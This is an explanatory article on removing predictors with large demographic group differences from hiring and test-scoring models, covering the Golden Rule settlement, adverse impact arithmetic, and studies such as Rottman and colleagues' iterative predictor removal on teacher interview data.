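# Removing predictors with large group differences: selection before or during training, and the cost in validity

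## What does it mean to remove a predictor because groups differ on it?

Employers, lenders and universities often rank people with a statistical model that combines many inputs into one score. Demographic groups differ on some of those inputs, so their average scores can differ, and a smaller share of the lower-scoring group then gets the job, loan or university place. Predictor removal is one way to shrink that difference. A developer finds the inputs on which groups differ most, drops them for everyone, and builds the model from the rest. But an input on which groups differ may also strongly predict who will do well.

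Most of the evidence comes from personnel selection, the branch of psychology that studies hiring. Psychologists in this field were dropping questions from ordinary tests long before computers scored job interviews.

### From a recorded interview to a score

In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) studied recorded interviews of 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at a single US organization. All five researchers worked for HireVue, which sells interview software. The interviews were asynchronous video interviews, in which applicants answered four set questions on video with no interviewer present. Employers typically use this format for screening, to cut a large pool of applicants down to a number that staff can evaluate properly (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*).

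Software transcribed the answers, which averaged 1,686 words per response, and the researchers turned the text into numbers in two ways. They made a column for each of 15,517 words, with a 1 if the applicant used the word and a 0 if not. Another 768 columns came from RoBERTa, a language model that converts text into a list of numbers reflecting both the words and their context. Each of the 16,285 columns is a predictor, which means any input to a score, such as a test result, one item on a test, a word in an interview, or a column in a loan file.

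The criterion is the outcome that the score is meant to predict. Here it was a rating of each teacher's quality on a single question, available for the 13,518 applicants whom the organization had hired. The researchers then fitted a ridge regression, which gives every predictor a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Training finds the weights that bring the scores close to the ratings, while a penalty on large weights keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

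Predictive validity is the correlation r between scores and the criterion among people whose data were not used to build the model. It is 0 when the scores carry no linear information about the outcome and 1 when they track it perfectly. With all 16,285 predictors, Rottman and colleagues obtained r = 0.556. By comparison, Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, puts mental ability tests at about 0.20 before the usual statistical corrections and 0.40 after them, and finds machine-learning scores comparable. Prediction in the teacher data was therefore unusually strong before any predictors were removed, and the results may not apply to an employer whose model starts out predicting weakly.

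Removing a predictor means deleting its column and refitting the model. The score is a weighted sum of the predictors, so the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of each predictor's weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages on it. If 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants use a word with a weight of 0.05, that word adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 points to the gap. Deleting the column removes that contribution, but refitting also changes the weights on the remaining predictors.

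### How large a gap is, and what it does to hiring

Researchers usually measure a group difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups, because points on a model's scale mean little by themselves. In the teacher data, before any predictors were removed, Black applicants scored 0.617 standard deviations below White applicants, Asian applicants 0.289 below, and Latino applicants 0.226 below. Applicants aged 40 or over scored 0.516 below younger ones, and men scored 0.065 below women. These figures contain some error because the company's software inferred each applicant's group from names and video stills, with a reported accuracy of 87% for ethnicity.

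Employers and regulators compare the rates at which groups are selected. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978.

The ratio can be calculated from d if scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the cutoff is the higher-scoring group's average, half of that group passes. The lower-scoring group's average is then d standard deviations below the cutoff, and the share of that group that passes is Φ(−d), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a point. For d = 0.2, 42% of the lower-scoring group passes, and dividing by 50% gives a ratio of about 0.84. For d = 0.7, 24% passes, and the ratio is about 0.48. At this cutoff, the ratio falls below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 once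 d exceeds roughly 0.25.

The cutoff matters a great deal. If a share p of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d) / p, which gives:

| Group difference (d) | 90% of higher-scoring group passes | 50% passes | 10% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.617 (Black–White gap, teacher data) | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

So the same scores can satisfy the rule when an employer rejects only the weakest applicants and fail it badly when the employer selects only the top tenth. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 at a moderate cutoff also takes a large cut in d. Halving the Black–White gap in the teacher data would raise the ratio from 0.54 to only about 0.76.

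### A gap is not the same thing as bias

Computer scientists often call any difference in group averages "bias" and any method that shrinks it "debiasing". Psychologists define bias more narrowly. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of 328 articles on the subject, distinguishes two kinds of systematic error from a difference in group averages.

Measurement bias is error that makes a measure too high or too low for one group. For example, speech-to-text services have made more mistakes with Black speakers than with White speakers, so a good answer may be garbled in transcription and score lower than it should. Predictive bias occurs when using the same line to predict an outcome from everyone's scores systematically over- or underpredicts that outcome for one group. Researchers check for it by comparing each group's prediction errors.

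Groups can differ in average score on an unbiased test. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tape measure, which is working correctly when it shows that men are taller than women on average. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional code for test developers in the United States, and the *Principles* of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology take the same position. The groups in an applicant pool may really differ in qualifications, for instance because poorer children attend worse-funded schools. A test that records this difference accurately has no measurement bias, even if the difference in schooling is unfair.

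Neither code treats a gap as harmless, however. The *Principles* call for closer scrutiny when there is a gap, with good reason. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes a growing consensus that assessments often disadvantage minority candidates who perform similarly on the job to White candidates.

The criterion needs scrutiny as well. In the teacher data, Black teachers' ratings were 0.444 below White teachers'. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of that gap reflects teaching and how much reflects the raters, and a model trained on the ratings will reproduce both and may enlarge them. The gap in predicted scores was 0.617, though the comparison is loose because only people who had been hired had ratings. Hickman and colleagues give one possible reason for a larger gap, which is that predicted scores tend to be less spread out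 than the ratings used to train the model, so the same difference in points becomes a larger d.

Rottman and colleagues give an example of how such a gap gets into the weights. If managers rate men lower than women, the phrase "my husband" can become a useful predictor of ratings because the speaker is probably a woman, even though the phrase has nothing to do with teaching. A predictor, or a combination of predictors, from which group membership can be inferred is a proxy. Deleting "my husband" loses nothing that an employer should want. But a word describing a well-planned lesson might show just as large a difference between groups, so a rule that deletes whatever differs most will sometimes delete predictors that are relevant to teaching.

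### The diversity–validity dilemma

This problem is older than machine learning. Cognitive ability tests have long been among the better predictors of job performance, but Black and Hispanic applicants score substantially lower on them on average. An employer who drops these tests hires a more diverse group but predicts performance less accurately. Personnel psychologists call this the diversity–validity dilemma.

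The tradeoff between validity and adverse impact is a pattern in the evidence, not a mathematical law. Campion notes that researchers historically thought it impossible to raise validity and lower adverse impact together, then cites a 2024 study that did both by using machine learning to score applicants' past experience. That study added information about skills. Achieving both by removing a predictor is harder because removal takes information away.

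Removing predictors is likely to reduce validity less when there are many to choose from. Dropping one test from a battery of five removes a fifth of the battery, while dropping hundreds of predictors from a set of 16,285 removes only a small share. Rottman and colleagues expected many of those predictors to combine large group differences with little predictive value. By that reasoning, removal suits interviews, résumés and other text better than a short set of traditional tests.

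### Where removal sits among the alternatives

Researchers sort methods for reducing group differences by when they act. Preprocessing changes the data before training, inprocessing changes the training itself, and postprocessing changes the resulting scores or decisions, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. Hickman and colleagues counted 264 mentions of preprocessing methods in the literature, 256 of inprocessing and 92 of postprocessing.

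Developers can remove predictors during preprocessing or inprocessing. In preprocessing removal, a developer might compare how often men and women use each word and delete the words with the largest differences before training a model. In inprocessing removal, the developer trains a model first, works out which predictors produce the gap in its scores, deletes those and retrains. The developer can use the trained model to determine whether a word widens or narrows the gap, which can't be determined from the raw counts alone. For example, a word that White applicants use more often narrows the Black–White gap if its weight is negative.

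Rottman and colleagues call their procedure, iterative predictor removal, a "premodeling" technique because each round of deletions comes before the next model is trained. Hickman and colleagues instead class it as inprocessing because a trained model determines which predictors are removed. Their term describes more clearly what the developer does.

Removal means dropping predictors that groups differ on but that are not themselves race or sex. Leaving out race and sex is a separate practice, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Nearly every hiring model already does this, and in many countries the law requires it. It does not guarantee equal scores, because other predictors can stand in for the missing columns. Fabris and colleagues give names and spoken languages on a CV, and voice and appearance in a video, as examples. The teacher model used neither sound nor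 image, and its scores still differed by group.

Removal also differs from transforming predictors separately for each group. A developer could rescale every predictor so that men and women have the same average and spread, which would keep all the predictors and close the gap on each. According to Hickman and colleagues, such transformations can work without much loss of validity, whereas removal tends to reduce it. But the same answer then earns a different score depending on the applicant's group, and the system has to know that group when scoring. In US hiring that counts as unlawful disparate treatment. Removal needs group data only while the developer is building the model. Afterwards the same formula applies to every applicant, which largely explains why employers accept a method known to reduce validity.

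### Who removes predictors

The best-known evidence of commercial use dates from April 2019, when Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 companies selling algorithmic hiring assessments. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own products, and three of those named the four-fifths rule. HireVue and pymetrics, which assesses candidates through computer games, gave the most detailed accounts. Both described building a model, testing it for adverse impact, removing or downweighting the predictors most correlated with the protected attribute, and testing again. Both also claimed on their websites that this could cut adverse impact significantly with little effect on accuracy. The researchers had no access to the models, and they found that vendors rarely published rigorous validation studies.

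HireVue has since changed its main method. According to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), the company now scores interviews with multipenalty optimization, which keeps every predictor but adds a penalty during training for group differences in the scores. If one ethnic group's passing rate is significantly lower than another's, staff look for input variables that are strongly related to ethnicity and have less effect on the model's performance, and "adjust" them, which could mean deleting them or only reducing their weight. In a 2026 guide for corporate buyers, HireVue again presents multipenalty optimization as the technique built into its scored interviews and games, with adverse impact tests before and after release. An undated HireVue support page still describes "finding and removing factors" that may cause adverse impact as a primary focus of development.

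Other vendors publish less about method than about results. Sapia's *Why fairness is a key step in the model build process* describes fairness as a constraint on model building, with the four-fifths rule and a maximum effect size as limits. Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* reports on the annual independent audit that New York City law requires. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* covers applications from September 2025 to February 2026 and reports no evidence of disparate impact. Audits like these are based on impact ratios, which don't show whether the vendor deleted predictors, penalized the gap during training, or measured something on which groups hardly differ. Rottman and colleagues observed in 2023 that the specific techniques vendors use are often unknown, and these documents don't show how many vendors still remove predictors in 2026.

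## How are predictors chosen for removal before training?

Developers who remove predictors during preprocessing can't use a trained model to decide which ones to remove, so they must choose based on how strongly each predictor relates to group membership, how well it relates to the job, or both.

### A limit on the difference

The simplest screen uses Cohen's d. The developer calculates d between two groups for every predictor, picks a limit such as 0.2, and removes any predictor that exceeds it. This requires only the predictors and each person's group, with no data on job performance, so an employer can run it on applicants who were never hired.

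For the same reason, the screen can't separate a useful predictor from a useless one. It also misses differences in rare predictors. A word that 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants use has a d of 0.23, so a limit of 0.2 removes it. A word that 2% of White applicants and 1% of Black applicants use has a d of only 0.08, so it stays in, even though White applicants use it twice as often. A text model can contain thousands of such words, and their small contributions to the gap add up.

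Some developers look at the correlation between each predictor and group membership instead. With two groups, the correlation follows from d:

r = d / √(d² + 1/(pq))

Here p and q are the two groups' shares of the sample. A d of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.10 if the groups are equal in size, but only 0.06 if one group makes up 10% of the sample. A fixed correlation cutoff therefore allows larger group differences when one group is a smaller share of the sample. For example, a cutoff of 0.10 removes predictors with a d above 0.20 when the groups are equal in size, but only those with a d above about 0.34 when one group makes up 10%.

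### How many predictors fail by chance

The d in a sample differs from the true d by chance. With n people in each group and no true difference, the standard error of d is about √(2/n), which is 0.14 for 100 people per group. A limit of 0.2 is then 1.41 standard errors from zero, and about 16% of predictors with no true difference will exceed it in one direction or the other. If none of the 16,285 predictors in the teacher data truly differed between two groups, a developer with samples of this size would still delete about 2,560 of them.

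| People per group | Standard error of d | Harmless predictors that exceed 0.2 | Number out of 16,285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 32% | 5,170 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 16% | 2,560 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 4.6% | 740 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 76 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | under 0.001% | under 1 |

These deletions take information out of the model without narrowing any real gap. Screening for several group differences deletes even more harmless predictors. If a developer with 100 people per group checks every predictor for differences by sex, by age and between Black and White applicants, and the three checks are independent, about 40% of harmless predictors will fail at least one.

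Sampling error also causes the screen to miss real differences. With 100 people per group, a predictor with a true d of 0.3 will have an observed d below 0.2 about a quarter of the time. The developer could delete a predictor only when its d is significantly above 0.2, which here means an observed d of about 0.43 or more. That would cut the false deletions from 2,560 to about 36, but the screen would then miss about 59% of predictors whose true d is 0.4. Only a larger sample reduces both errors. The teacher study had 32,989 applicants, so sampling error was a minor problem for its larger groups. An employer with 500 applicants, 50 of them Black, has a standard error of about 0.15 and should expect results like those in the second row of the table.

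### The Golden Rule settlement

The best-known limit on group differences came from a lawsuit. In 1975 Illinois introduced a new licensing exam for insurance agents, written by Educational Testing Service (ETS). The head of the Golden Rule Insurance Company later said only about 31% of people passed at first, compared with 60–70% on the previous exam, and that the company's managers in Chicago had given up trying to recruit Black agents. ETS revised the exam in 1976, and the overall pass rate rose to 70–75%. Golden Rule and five people who had failed still sued ETS and the state that year, alleging that the exam was racially biased and not related closely enough to the work.

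The parties settled out of court in November 1984, with no admission of wrongdoing. *Conceptualizations of test bias and adverse impact* (Tesh, 1990), a doctoral dissertation on the settlement, gives the pass rates for the last year before it took effect. On the life insurance exam, 83% of White and 59% of Black examinees passed, an adverse impact ratio of about 0.71. On the accident and health exam, 74% of White and 41% of Black examinees passed, a ratio of about 0.55. Both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold.

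The settlement told ETS how to choose test items. An item qualified for preferred use if it met two conditions:

- At least 40% of Black examinees, 40% of White examinees and 40% of all examinees answered it correctly.
- The percentages of Black and White examinees who answered it correctly differed by no more than 15 points.

An item failed a condition only if it missed the limit by a statistically significant margin. Within each content area of the exam, ETS had to use the qualifying items first, starting with those that had the smallest Black–White difference. It could use other items only when the qualifying ones ran out, again starting with the smallest difference. Selecting items within content areas kept the exam's coverage of topics intact.

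One supporter of the rule, David White, called it an "objective, publicly reviewable standard" for eliminating biased items (Education Week, 1984). White directed a project on cultural bias in testing for the National Conference of Black Lawyers. A 1985 settlement over Alabama's teacher certification tests included a similar rule, which gave preference to items with a group difference of no more than 5 points. Legislators in at least five states also proposed similar rules, but none had become law by 1990.

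Accounts conflict on whether the settlement's rule worked in Illinois, and they come from people with a stake in the answer. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, wrote that there was significant evidence it had worked. Shapiro had been Golden Rule's consultant in the case, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in the law firm that represented it. ETS president Gregory Anrig said in 1987 that settling had been a mistake and that the results so far did not suggest a higher pass rate for Black examinees. ThinkAdvisor's *Group Criticizes Agent Licensing Programs* (2009) describes a survey by the Coalition for Financial Security, an interest group, which found double-digit racial gaps in pass rates on state life insurance exams 25 years after the settlement. Most states had never adopted the rule, so the survey is weak evidence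 about its effect.

### Why the rule discards good items

Testing specialists objected that the rule would remove items because they measured well. Suppose 70% of White examinees and 30% of Black examinees know the material, perhaps because they had different access to training. On a good item, 80% of people who know the material answer correctly and 40% of those who don't, whatever their race. White examinees then get it right 68% of the time and Black examinees 52%. The 16-point difference is over the limit.

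On a poor item, 65% of people who know the material might answer correctly, compared with 55% of people who don't. White examinees would then get it right 62% of the time and Black examinees 58%. The difference is only 4 points, so the poor item goes into the test ahead of the good one. For both items, the gap between the groups equals the gap between informed and uninformed examinees (40 points for the good item, 10 for the poor one) multiplied by 0.4, the difference between the groups in the share who are informed. When groups really differ in what a test measures, the items with the smallest gaps tend to be the ones that measure it worst.

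Linn and Drasgow (1987), in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, applied the rule to the SAT, the US college admissions test. They concluded that it was ineffective at finding biased items and might make tests less reliable and valid. Only 25 of 85 verbal items qualified. Many of the others were hard items that failed the 40% floor, even though Black and White examinees did about equally well on them. Dropping these items could even widen the gap in total scores.

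Other studies that Tesh reviews found similar results, with one exception. Marco found that the Black–White gap on the SAT was often largest on items of middle difficulty, which usually contribute most to a test's reliability (the consistency of its scores). When Marco assembled a verbal test under a version of the rule, reliability fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for Black examinees and from 0.90 to 0.85 for White examinees. Hackett and colleagues built two sections of a graduate admissions test to minimize the gap, and reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.71 in one and from 0.69 to 0.58 in the other. But the sections' correlations with college grades rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21 and from 0.25 to 0.27. This is weak evidence for the rule because only 64 Black examinees took these sections, many examinees didn't report their grades, and the test wasn't meant to predict undergraduate grades.

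Tesh ran the most complete trial, with 1,807 students in Georgia who took reading and mathematics tests in eighth grade and again in tenth. She removed the eighth-grade items that broke the rule and checked how well the remaining items predicted tenth-grade scores. She did this twice. In the lenient version, as in the settlement, an item had to miss a limit by a statistically significant margin before she removed it. In the strict version, missing it by any amount was enough. Black students scored lower on every test, and her standard errors imply the following values of d:

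| Eighth-grade test | Items | Black–White difference (d) | Correlation with tenth-grade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all items | 127 | 1.08 | 0.865 |
| Mathematics, lenient version | 86 | 0.84 | 0.808 |
| Mathematics, strict version | 61 | 0.70 | 0.749 |
| Reading, all items | 122 | 0.94 | 0.783 |
| Reading, lenient version | 108 | 0.83 | 0.758 |
| Reading, strict version | 93 | 0.74 | 0.731 |

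The rule shrank the gap, contrary to what Linn and Drasgow feared for the SAT. These tests were much easier than the SAT, so few items fell below the 40% floor, and most of the items that failed the rule failed because of their gap. But prediction worsened with each reduction in d, and even the strict version left a large gap. Part of the loss occurred because the tests got shorter. Tesh estimated that the strict mathematics test would have reached 0.781 at its original length, so nearly three-quarters of the drop from 0.865 was due to which items she removed rather than how many.

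The trial is limited as evidence about hiring. Its criterion was another school test with a similar racial gap, and the results might differ if the criterion were job performance. The trial also measured the gap among the same students whose answers were used to choose which items to remove, so removing those items would probably shrink the gap a little less among new students.

Lloyd Bond, a measurement specialist writing in 1987 from what he called a minority perspective, agreed that the rule was misguided but defended the idea behind it. He objected to fixed limits that apply regardless of how well an item measures, but thought test developers could reasonably consider group differences when choosing between items that were otherwise about equally good. Choosing the item with the smaller gap in such cases loses little validity, and a developer with thousands of overlapping words to choose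 from should find many that are about equally good. Identifying them requires data on the criterion, though, while applying a plain limit on d does not.

### Comparing people of equal ability

Test developers can find biased items more precisely by checking for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. The good item in the example above has none, despite its 16-point gap, because Black and White examinees with the same knowledge of the material do equally well on it.

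The common Mantel-Haenszel method uses people's total test scores to match them on ability. At each score level k, the developer counts how many people in the first group answered the item correctly (Aₖ) and incorrectly (Bₖ), does the same for the second group (Cₖ and Dₖ), and combines the levels into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ)

Nₖ is the number of people at that level. A value of 1 means the item works the same way for both groups on average, and a value above 1 means it favors the first group. The total score used for matching must include the item being examined. Lewis explains why in *A Note on the Value of Including the Studied Item*, building on a 1988 proof by Holland and Thayer for tests whose items differ only in difficulty.

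This method also detects biased items that a limit on the raw gap would miss. Suppose 70% of informed White examinees and 85% of informed Black examinees answer an item correctly, compared with 40% of uninformed White examinees and 50% of uninformed Black examinees. If 70% of White and 30% of Black examinees are informed, as before, about 61% of each group answers correctly. The Golden Rule procedure would select this item among the first, although it favors Black examinees at both levels of knowledge.

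If most of the items on a test are biased in the same direction, the total score is biased too, and matching people on it hides the problem. The method is also hard to apply to interviews. A transcript has no natural total score to match on, because its words aren't questions that all measure the same ability. A developer could match people on their performance ratings instead, but only those already hired have ratings, and the ratings may themselves be biased.

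### Checking whether a predictor is relevant to the job

Experts can also review predictors for their relevance to the work, without looking at group differences. Hickman and colleagues recommend using theory to choose predictors that plausibly reflect what the employer wants to measure. A structured interview is supposed to evaluate the content of people's answers, so scoring tone of voice or facial expression adds irrelevant information, and leaving out the words omits what the interview is meant to measure. They also describe a method in which the developer starts with predictors known to be meaningfully related to the criterion, whatever their adverse impact, and adds others only if they don't increase adverse impact.

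Expert review needs no data on group membership, so small samples don't affect it. It does need predictors that a person can understand. An expert can judge whether "my husband" is relevant to teaching, but can't do the same for the 768 RoBERTa columns in the teacher data, because they have no individual meaning. Reviewers also can't easily predict which relevant predictors will show a group difference. Tesh read through the items that broke the Golden Rule limits and found no common format or content.

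Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose the input accountability test, a statistical check of a predictor's relevance. They designed it for lenders as well as employers, because lenders may use thousands of variables to assess borrowers. The developer first names a legitimate target, such as the strength needed for warehouse work. The developer then regresses the predictor on the target and keeps the residuals, the part of the predictor that the target doesn't account for. If the residuals still differ between groups, the predictor fails the test.

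Suppose that women average 1 standard deviation below men in strength and 1.5 below them in height, and that height and strength correlate at 0.5 within each sex. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, regressing height on strength gives a slope of 0.7, so strength accounts for 0.7 standard deviations of the gap in height. The other 0.8 remains, so height is removed. If women score 0.5 standard deviations lower on a lifting test, entirely because of strength, no gap remains after the regression and the test is kept. A limit of 0.2 on d would have removed both predictors.

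The result depends on how well the employer can measure the target. If the only measure of strength is a supervisor's rating, and half the variation in those ratings within each sex is random error, the regression removes too little. About 0.22 of the lifting test's gap remains, so a perfectly job-relevant test fails if the sample is large enough. In a small sample, a proxy such as height may pass because its remaining gap isn't statistically significant. A predictor can also pass by tracking a biased target.

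### Removing whatever reveals the group

All the screens so far examine predictors one at a time, so they can miss small differences that add up. If a hundred independent predictors each have a d of 0.19, all of them pass a limit of 0.2. Yet given one random person from each group, a model that uses all the predictors together can tell which person belongs to which group about 91% of the time. This probability, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. Hickman and colleagues call the predictability of group membership "potential bias" and list it as one measure of fairness in training data.

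A developer can use such a model to choose which predictors to remove. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) did this in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* with 733 people, mostly university students, who recorded mock interviews for a generic managerial job. Each person answered six questions. Trained research assistants, usually four per interview, rated how strongly they would recommend hiring the person and how well they expected the person to perform.

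The researchers then dropped some of the women from the sample so that it contained 262 men and 262 women with nearly identical average ratings. Since these ratings were the criterion, a gender gap in the predicted scores had to come from the predictors and the model.

Software extracted about 5,653 verbal predictors (words, phrases and categories of words), 125 vocal ones such as loudness, and 250 visual ones from facial expressions and movement. The researchers trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on each type of predictor and on all of them together. They compared a baseline that used every predictor unchanged with norming, which rescaled each predictor separately for men and women, and with removal. To choose which predictors to remove, they trained a random forest to predict gender, deleted the 10 predictors that contributed most, retrained it,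 and repeated this until none were left. They then went back to the set of predictors for which the model's predictions of gender had been closest to chance.

Removal here counts as preprocessing even though it involves training a model repeatedly, because that model predicts gender and not the criterion. It left about 3,760 verbal predictors, 8 vocal ones and no visual ones. The results are averages over 100 random divisions of the sample:

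| Predictors | Approach | Accuracy (rank correlation with ratings) | Predictability of gender (AUROC) | Accuracy for women minus accuracy for men | Adverse impact ratio, top 10% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Baseline | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| All | Norming | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| All | Removal | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Verbal | Baseline | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
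| Verbal | Norming | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Verbal | Removal | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Vocal | Baseline | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Vocal | Norming | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Vocal | Removal | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Visual | Baseline | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Visual | Norming | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Visual | Removal | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The last row is hard to interpret, because the paper also reports that no visual predictors survived removal.

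With all the predictors, removal made gender nearly impossible to guess and made the model equally accurate for men and women, but accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38. Norming preserved accuracy but had little other benefit, and it made gender easier to guess from words, raising the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.99. A likely reason is that most people never use most words, so they score zero on them. Rescaling men's and women's scores separately turns those zeros into slightly different numbers for each gender, which a decision tree can use to tell them apart.

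The rise in the adverse impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.87 reflects a change in only a few selections. The top 10% of 524 people is about 52, so the rise amounts to moving roughly two places from one gender to the other. The ratio also varied a good deal between divisions of the sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. It is always calculated by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one, so it doesn't show whether men or women were selected at the lower rate.

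Booth and colleagues judged removal to give the best balance, using either all the predictors or only the verbal ones. But their table also contains an option that loses less accuracy, for an employer who mainly wants a better impact ratio. The verbal baseline, with no removal, had the same ratio of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.45. Leaving out voice and face altogether, which an expert might do on grounds of relevance, lowered accuracy by 0.01, while removing everything that revealed gender lowered it by 0.08. In return for the further loss of 0.07, removal produced a model that couldn't identify gender and that worked equally well for men and women.

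The AUROC of 0.51 probably somewhat understates how well gender can be predicted in new applicants, because the researchers chose which predictors to keep using the same 524 people on whom they later calculated it. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, since the researchers didn't use the ratings to choose which predictors to remove. But those figures measure agreement with people who watched the same interviews, not success in a job.

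### Screening student data

Universities face a similar choice when they predict which students will drop out or fail. Hickman and colleagues cite FairEd, a framework that Vásquez and colleagues developed in 2022, as their example of removing predictors before training, though it covers much more than removal. Vásquez and colleagues applied it to a dropout model at a Chilean university and found risks of unfairness by income and between demographic groups. A university using FairEd first checks its data for such risks, then compares possible models on several measures of fairness, and then works out whether it can reduce unfair outcomes without making predictions worse. Vásquez and colleagues recommend telling decision-makers how much worse the predictions would be under a fairer model before they choose one. A developer could report the same for any of the screens above by training models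 with and without the predictors it would remove.

*Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* (Lin and Stinar, 2026) compared four preprocessing methods that keep every predictor and aim to reduce gender differences in predictions of who would pass a course. The methods reweight students, add synthetic ones, or adjust predictor values to make men and women more alike. Lin and Stinar found no clear relationship between how much a method changed the data and how much fairer the predictions became.

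The results also varied widely between datasets. On a mathematics course with 395 students, adjusting the predictors cut the gap between men's and women's predicted pass rates from 27 percentage points to 2, but the AUROC for predicting who would pass fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Reweighting the students cut the gap to 4 points and raised the AUROC to 0.61. On a physics course with 714 students, adjusting the predictors raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.89.

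Datasets this small would be a poor basis for screening by d. The smallest of the four had 87 men, 58 women and 31 predictors. At that size the standard error of d is about 0.17, so a limit of 0.2 would flag around seven of the 31 predictors even if men and women didn't differ on any of them.

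## How are predictors removed using a trained model, and what did the main trial find?

In inprocessing removal, a developer trains a model and uses its weights to choose which predictors to delete. Rottman and colleagues developed a detailed version called iterative predictor removal and tested it on the teacher data. Hiring companies commonly claimed to remove predictors, but the researchers knew of no earlier study that had explained how to do so with thousands of predictors while tracking validity.

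### The seven steps

The developer goes through these steps:

1. Train a model on all the predictors and use it to score everyone.
2. Find the highest-scoring group in each demographic category, such as White applicants for ethnicity. This is the reference group. Calculate Cohen's d between its scores and those of each other group in the category.
3. For each predictor j and each pair of groups k, calculate the predictor's part in the gap: wⱼ × (x̄ₕ − x̄ₗ). Here wⱼ is the predictor's weight, x̄ₕ is the reference group's average on the predictor, and x̄ₗ is the lower-scoring group's average. The result is negative if the predictor narrows the gap.
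4. Calculate the predictor's impact on the scores: |wⱼ| × SDⱼ. This is how far a score moves, up or down, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.
5. Divide the part in the gap by the impact. Call the ratio fⱼₖ.
6. Add up the ratios for all the pairs, multiplying each by the size of that pair's gap in scores: fⱼ = Σ |dₖ| × fⱼₖ.
7. Delete the predictors with the highest fⱼ, retrain the model on the rest, and go back to step 2.

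The teacher data have five pairs: Black–White, Asian–White, Latino–White, applicants aged 40 or over and younger ones, and men and women. Step 6 matters when a predictor widens one gap and narrows another. For example, if a word has a ratio of 0.23 for the Black–White pair, where the gap starts at 0.617, and 0 for the others, its total is 0.617 × 0.23 = 0.142. If the word also favors older applicants, with a ratio of −0.23 for the age pair, its total falls to 0.142 − 0.516 × 0.23 = 0.023, and it will probably stay in the model. The procedure acts mainly on the largest gaps, so a word that only favors women over men, again with a ratio of 0.23, has a total of 0.065 × 0.23 = 0.015.

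The developer has to decide how many predictors to delete in each round and when to stop. Rottman and colleagues suggest starting by deleting 0.5% of the predictors per round for 100 rounds, and using smaller batches if the gap and validity both drop sharply each round. They recommend plotting the gap against validity after each round to see where further deletions stop narrowing the gap but continue to reduce validity.

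Only training the model requires performance ratings, so the developer can calculate group differences using data from anyone whose group is known, including applicants the employer never hired. This helps because employers usually have far more applicants than rated employees. The formulas above are for a linear model, in which each predictor has a single weight. For other models, Rottman and colleagues recommend fitting a simpler model to the complex model's scores and using it to rank the predictors.

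### The size of the weight cancels out

The ratio in step 5 appears to compare what a predictor adds to the gap with what it adds to the model. In a linear model, however, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

fⱼₖ = wⱼ(x̄ₕ − x̄ₗ) / (|wⱼ| × SDⱼ) = sign(wⱼ) × (x̄ₕ − x̄ₗ) / SDⱼ

Only the sign of the weight is left. The rest is the difference between the groups on the predictor, in standard deviations, which is almost the same d that a developer would calculate in a screen before training. (The small discrepancy arises because SDⱼ is the predictor's overall standard deviation, while Cohen's d uses the standard deviation within groups.)

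If 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants use a word, its ratio is about 0.23 whether its weight is 0.05 or 0.0005, so it ranks the same in both cases. But deleting the word narrows the gap, before retraining, by 0.005 points in the first case and 0.00005 in the second.

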